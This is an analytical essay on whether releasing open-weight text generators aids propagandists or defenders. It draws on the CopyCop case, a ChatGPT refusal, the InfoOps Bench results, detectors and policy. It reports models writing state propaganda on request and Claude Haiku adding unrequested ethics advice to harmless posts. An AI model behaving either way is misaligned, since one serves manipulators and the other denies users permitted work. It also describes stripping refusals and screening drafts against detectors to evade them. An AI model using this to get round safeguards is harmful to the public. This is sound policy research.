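Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced the argument that openness helps defenders to computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker first and publish the flaw later. The maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet, so publication tends to leave users safer.

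In other fields, published flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Owners could protect themselves only by replacing the locks in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe judge which case new research resembles by asking whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They ask the same about defenders, along with how many people will work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to put in place.

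How much the open release of a text generator helps attackers depends on who they are. A government with its own AI researchers may not need a published model, and someone who cannot operate one gains nothing from it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a generator but could not have made it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing the weights widens this zone to include people who can't afford to train a model.

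Defenders also differ in how much they gain from open release. Facebook employs many AI researchers and would probably have discovered most of what it needed on its own, while a university or a newsroom gains more from a model that someone else has released.

The answers about solutions are less encouraging. Criminals once used a cloned voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Legislators who treat a fluent letter as a sign of a concerned citizen have a similar weakness, which a software update can't fix.

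Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion isn't a complete case for secrecy.

### Measuring only the added risk

Four years later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already cause with existing tools. Some of the 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or distribute open models. The method has six steps, applied here to two uses of text generators.

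| Step | Covert influence operation | Targeted phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | A state unit or hired firm fills fake sites and accounts with text | Criminals write a personal email to each target |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Copied articles, paid writers, hosted generators | Generic scam emails, research by hand, hosted generators |
| 3. Existing defences | Platforms remove accounts that behave suspiciously | Email filters, a second proof of identity |
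| 4. Evidence of added risk | Operators escape a provider's bans, but nobody has shown that they reach more people | Small open models raised click rates in the German university trial |
| 5. Ease of defending against it | Platforms can go on judging accounts by behaviour | The second proof still limits what a stolen password can do |
| 6. Assumptions | Investigators have seen a fair sample of operations | Clicks lead to losses |

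Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they reviewed left out part of this analysis. One of the six, Musser's cost model, showed that a generator makes posts cheaper to write, but not whether the posts would influence anyone or whether platforms would remove them. Like the sceptics, Kapoor and colleagues expected propaganda to cost more to distribute than to write.

They were probably too confident about phishing. They cited email filters as an existing defence that works whether a person or a machine wrote the message, but the commercial filters in the German trial caught almost none of the phishing emails. The evidence that open release adds risk is also incomplete, because the trial did not compare open models with hosted ones. Heiding and colleagues' automated emails did as well as those written by their experts, so a hosted model might have worked equally well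 for a criminal until the provider noticed.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework and that of Kapoor and colleagues can disagree about the same release. Suppose ten developers each plan to publish an equally good generator. Each release adds almost no risk if the other nine are published anyway, yet together they give everyone access to such a generator. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tell researchers to ignore what others are about to publish and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, so their result depends heavily on which one is used. One more small open model in 2026 adds very little to what propagandists already have, but the practice of publishing such models may have added more.

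### CopyCop's private generator

CopyCop is the best-documented case of propagandists running an open-weight model themselves. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes the network as very likely the work of John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence and the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise. Between January and September 2025, its operators set up more than 300 websites. Most posed as news outlets in the United States, France and Germany, and a few published in Turkish, Ukrainian or Swahili, languages new to the network.

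DC Weekly, an earlier site with ties to the network, used OpenAI's GPT-3. By 2025, the operators were very likely using versions of Meta's Llama 3 altered to remove refusals. They ran these on their own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for. Dougan told a meeting in Moscow that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and that he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune one. In a French television interview, he showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. Recorded Future named two candidate models with 8 billion parameters each, but chose them partly because they were the most popular downloads that fit his description.

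CopyCop had government funding and still relied on a free American model, which weakens the argument that a serious adversary would simply build its own generator. The Russian state might have been able to supply something else. CopyCop's operators, though, seem to have been capable of running and altering an existing model but not of training their own.

Open weights gave the operators a generator that they could train on Russian state media and that no provider could switch off, and kept OpenAI from seeing what they were doing. The output probably lost some quality, since removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. Several sites published the model's confused replies to its instructions, including a reply that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Poor checking was also to blame, because DC Weekly had published similar notes from an unaltered GPT-3.

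Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on such threats, calls CopyCop's impact "significant" compared with other Russian networks. It attributes this to targeted stories, often with faked documents or interviews, and to the pro-Russian influencers who spread them. CopyCop used its text generator mostly to rewrite ordinary news so that its sites would look real. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media, while the other 29 republished rewritten news.

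DC Weekly filled its pages with copied articles before it had a generator, so the operators could probably have filled 300 sites that way too. The copies would have been easier to trace and harder to produce in Swahili. Open release therefore seems to have given CopyCop more sites in more languages and freedom from supervision, but there is no evidence that the rewritten news itself won many readers.

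### A refused plan that went ahead

In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments, complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

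ChatGPT's refusal evidently did not stop the campaign, but the campaign achieved little. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, attached to videos with at most four views and to posts that mostly drew no reaction. The most viewed cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals probably limited its reach more than the refusal did, though OpenAI may not have found everything the operators posted.

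The user also claimed that police teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nothing ties either model to the campaign against Takaichi. OpenAI judged only that its own models had probably not generated the material it found. The province supposedly had 300 people working on influence operations, so staff could have written the campaign's few visible posts without any model.

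View counts are a poor measure of some of the unit's other work, because a threatening message can do harm with only one reader. The user described operators who sent terrorist images to a critic, posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and posted false news of another dissident's death. The user also reported that some targets had become less active or given up. Open models might help with such harassment by profiling targets and translating messages, but there is no comparison with what the police could do before they had such models.

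### What defenders built with published models

Researchers have used published model weights for much of their work on detection and watermarking, but some of the most useful tests needed only a generator's output.

| Work | Access it used |
|---|---|
| GLTR, Binoculars and FastDetectGPT | Published models, to calculate how predictable each word is |
| OpenAI's final GPT-2 detector | Samples of GPT-2's text and the published RoBERTa model |
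| Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark | Open models, because the researchers had to control each choice of word |
| Nemecek and colleagues' test of SynthID-Text | The public version of the watermark and two open models |
| Tests of commercial detectors by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI | Text from leading models, without their weights |

Kapoor and colleagues list watermarking among the research that open models made possible. They also point out that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. A downloaded model remains available as long as somebody keeps a copy.

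The best detectors, however, are not open. Pangram, a commercial product, missed far less machine-written text than Binoculars and FastDetectGPT did at the same false-positive rate, although the tests used different texts and generators. Pangram's performance on text from hosted models still suggests that defenders can detect a generator's writing without its weights, as OpenAI's work on GPT-2 indicated.

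Companies that sell detectors may have built them on published models and research, so open release could have contributed to these closed products too. Outsiders can't tell how much it contributed without knowing how the companies built them.

Good detectors have also played little visible part in exposing operations. Recorded Future linked CopyCop's sites through shared servers, domain registrations and email addresses, and recognised machine-written articles from notes the operators had forgotten to delete. OpenAI found the Chinese police campaign because one of its participants used ChatGPT. Zellers's argument depends on defenders using detectors they could not have built without a published generator, and neither case is an example of this.

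### Whether a published detector helps evaders

As OpenAI acknowledged in 2019, publishing a detector lets propagandists screen their drafts. If each draft has the same independent chance of passing, and the detector catches a share s of them, then the average number of drafts needed for each post that passes is

1 / (1 − s)

If a detector catches 90 per cent of drafts, a propagandist must generate ten for every one that passes. At one cent of computing per draft, the figure used earlier for Musser's model, that costs 10 cents. If the detector catches 99 per cent, the propagandist needs 100 drafts, which cost $1, more than the 40 cents for a post by a human writer. A strong detector can therefore make the simplest form of evasion unprofitable, even when attackers have a copy of it.

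Keeping the detector behind a paid service would barely change these costs. Pangram's list price works out to about 0.16 cents per short text, so testing ten drafts would add less than two cents. The seller's main advantage is that it can notice a customer who submits hundreds of versions of the same post. Someone who downloads a detector can test drafts in private and train a generator to produce text that the detector passes as human-written.

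Grover's developers saw a version of this problem when they used their detector to filter Grover's articles. The articles that passed were harder to detect until the developers retrained the detector on many such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. A platform could partly address this objection by publishing its method and test results while keeping its detector private and continually retraining it. Outside researchers could still check the general approach, but not the detector used on people's posts.

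### Refusals on hosted models

The main alternative to open release is to host the model and control its use. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested one of those controls, the refusal of harmful requests, in *InfoOps Bench*. Their system collects about a million items a week from media outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and extracts claims that would be harmful if people believed them. Each week they sample 50 claims and ask every model to write social media content that promotes them, using four kinds of prompt that range from a plain request for a post to one that casts the model as a news influencer.

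Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model, judges the replies. A model counts as complying if its reply repeats the claim at full strength or makes it more harmful. The judge agreed with human raters 92 per cent of the time on this main question.

The July 2026 results covered 17 models from eight companies. As a control, the researchers asked for posts about 50 harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

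| Models | Complied with state-linked claims | Complied with harmless claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude (three models) | 9.0–13.2% | 70–72% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 88% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (three models) | 44.5–53.6% | 95–97% |
| DeepSeek V4 (two models) | 61.7–66.6% | 96% |
| Google's Gemini (two models) | 63.8–65.7% | 98–100% |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 91% |
| Z.ai's GLM 5.2 | 75.6% | 99% |
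| Google's Gemma 4 | 78.3% | 97% |
| Mistral's Ministral (three models) | 87.9–90.7% | 95–97% |

Every model complied at least some of the time. Gemini, which Google hosts, was about as compliant as Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download, so a propagandist could get help from a capable model without open weights. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' warning against assuming that closed models are safe.

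Some of the most cautious models got their scores partly by avoiding politics. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70 per cent of the harmless requests, because it often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. Political censorship can also be mistaken for safety. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 96 per cent of the harmless claims but only 18 per cent of factually grounded claims critical of China.

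The models differed in what they wrote, which the compliance rates do not measure. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time, but removed most or all of the harmful content from 35 per cent of its replies and never made a claim worse. The Ministral models made claims worse in more than 60 per cent of replies. In an earlier run, one of them added an invented accusation about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons".

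The benchmark probably understates the difference between open and hosted models, because Quelle and colleagues ran all 17 models unmodified through an online service. Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, as CopyCop's operators apparently did. All the prompts were in English, and the researchers expect models to comply more often in other languages. They also included some claims that were misleading or unverifiable rather than false, and did not test whether the posts would persuade anyone.

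Refusals are a weak defence against an attacker who can choose between models. Claude's refusals don't protect the public from a propagandist who has an adequate alternative, and the results show that several companies offer one.

### Monitoring and threat reports

Monitoring and bans can work even when a model complies, but InfoOps Bench did not test them. A provider may let a suspicious user generate posts for weeks, work out which accounts publish them, and then close the user's account and warn the platforms. Musser's model suggests that bans raise a propagandist's costs very little when a good open model is available. CopyCop's move to its own servers fits that prediction, but it is only one case.

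Monitoring also lets OpenAI publish reports that help other companies, journalists and the people targeted, even when a ban merely sends the operator elsewhere. OpenAI needed the prompt to show that six posts generated from it received very different numbers of views. It learned about the tactics of the Chinese police because one user had ChatGPT edit a police unit's paperwork. If that user had used a local copy of Qwen instead, the public might never have learned that a plan ChatGPT had refused to help with went ahead.

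Developers of open models can't produce such reports about people who run the models privately. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call this a loss of visibility, meaning that the developer cannot watch for patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has reason to play the problem down.

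Third parties can still observe some use of open models. Many people run the models on commercial hosting services, which know which model each customer uses and could look for abuse on the developer's behalf. Investigators can also study websites and accounts from outside, as they did with CopyCop, but they learn much less about what the operators intended.

Monitoring reduces honest users' privacy, because a company must be able to examine their conversations. A hospital or bank may need a local model because it can't send confidential records to anyone else. Threat reports also depend on a company's willingness to publish evidence that customers have misused its product.

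### Policy on open weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, examined the question in 2024. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) recommends that the government monitor open models for emerging risks without restricting those available at the time. In the full report, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and it wanted the government to keep the option of restricting future models.

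Supporters of open weights point to lower costs, competition, research and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made the case to American lawmakers on 2 December 2026, citing cost among its reasons. Supporters of limits reply that publication is irreversible. Nobody can recall a downloaded model or make its users install a safer version, whereas a hosted model's provider can correct a mistake for everyone at once. Tse and colleagues accept both arguments and recommend that developers set stricter thresholds for publishing weights than for hosting a model.

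The Trump administration has mostly favoured openness for American models. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). In August 2026 the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that open models might face the review later if they made a breakthrough. It also reported that the review concerned cybersecurity abilities, so propaganda was apparently not a criterion for open or closed models.

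Critics of the exemption want the review to cover open models too. A government can test what these models are able to do once their refusals are removed, which is what an attacker would care about. An article in Tech Policy Press discusses the common objection that testing open models' safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. The objection is sound for refusals, but it doesn't apply to tests of what a model can do without them.

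Attitudes to Chinese open models are less friendly. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026), Uren expected Washington to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist and reported that Beijing was considering its own export limits. By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

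Export law has so far affected hosted models more than open-weight ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The government later eased the block. Tech Policy Press noted in July that open-weight models had avoided such restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication.

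Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because those models need a lot of computing power. But CopyCop apparently needed only an 8-billion-parameter model that was already public. Restricting future releases would leave that model in use, so for deceptive text it could matter only where a stronger generator would achieve something a small one can't. That is more likely with long persuasive conversations than with filler for fake newspapers.

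### The comparison that would decide it

Whether open release has helped defenders more than attackers depends on

net effect = harm that defenders prevent because of the release − harm that attackers add because of it

Nobody has measured how much the open release of text generators has helped defenders or attackers. Researchers could estimate the added harm from attackers by following operators whom a provider has banned. Some will switch to an open model, some to another hosted model, and some back to human writers. If those who switched to open models kept their audiences or their income from fraud while similar operators lost theirs, open weights would have made a real difference to them. Providers know whom they banned and when, and platforms know how many people saw each network's posts, but they would have to combine their records. Because operators choose what to switch to, researchers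 would also need to compare groups with similar accounts, budgets and skills.

The corresponding test for defenders would give two teams of investigators the same large sample of accounts, some from known operations. One team could use tools that require a generator's weights, while the other could use only tools built from the generator's output or through hosted access. The test would measure how many more operations the first team found, and how much sooner, at the same rate of false accusations. Higher accuracy at detecting generated essays would not show whether access to the weights helped defenders, because a platform can stop an operation without knowing what wrote its posts.
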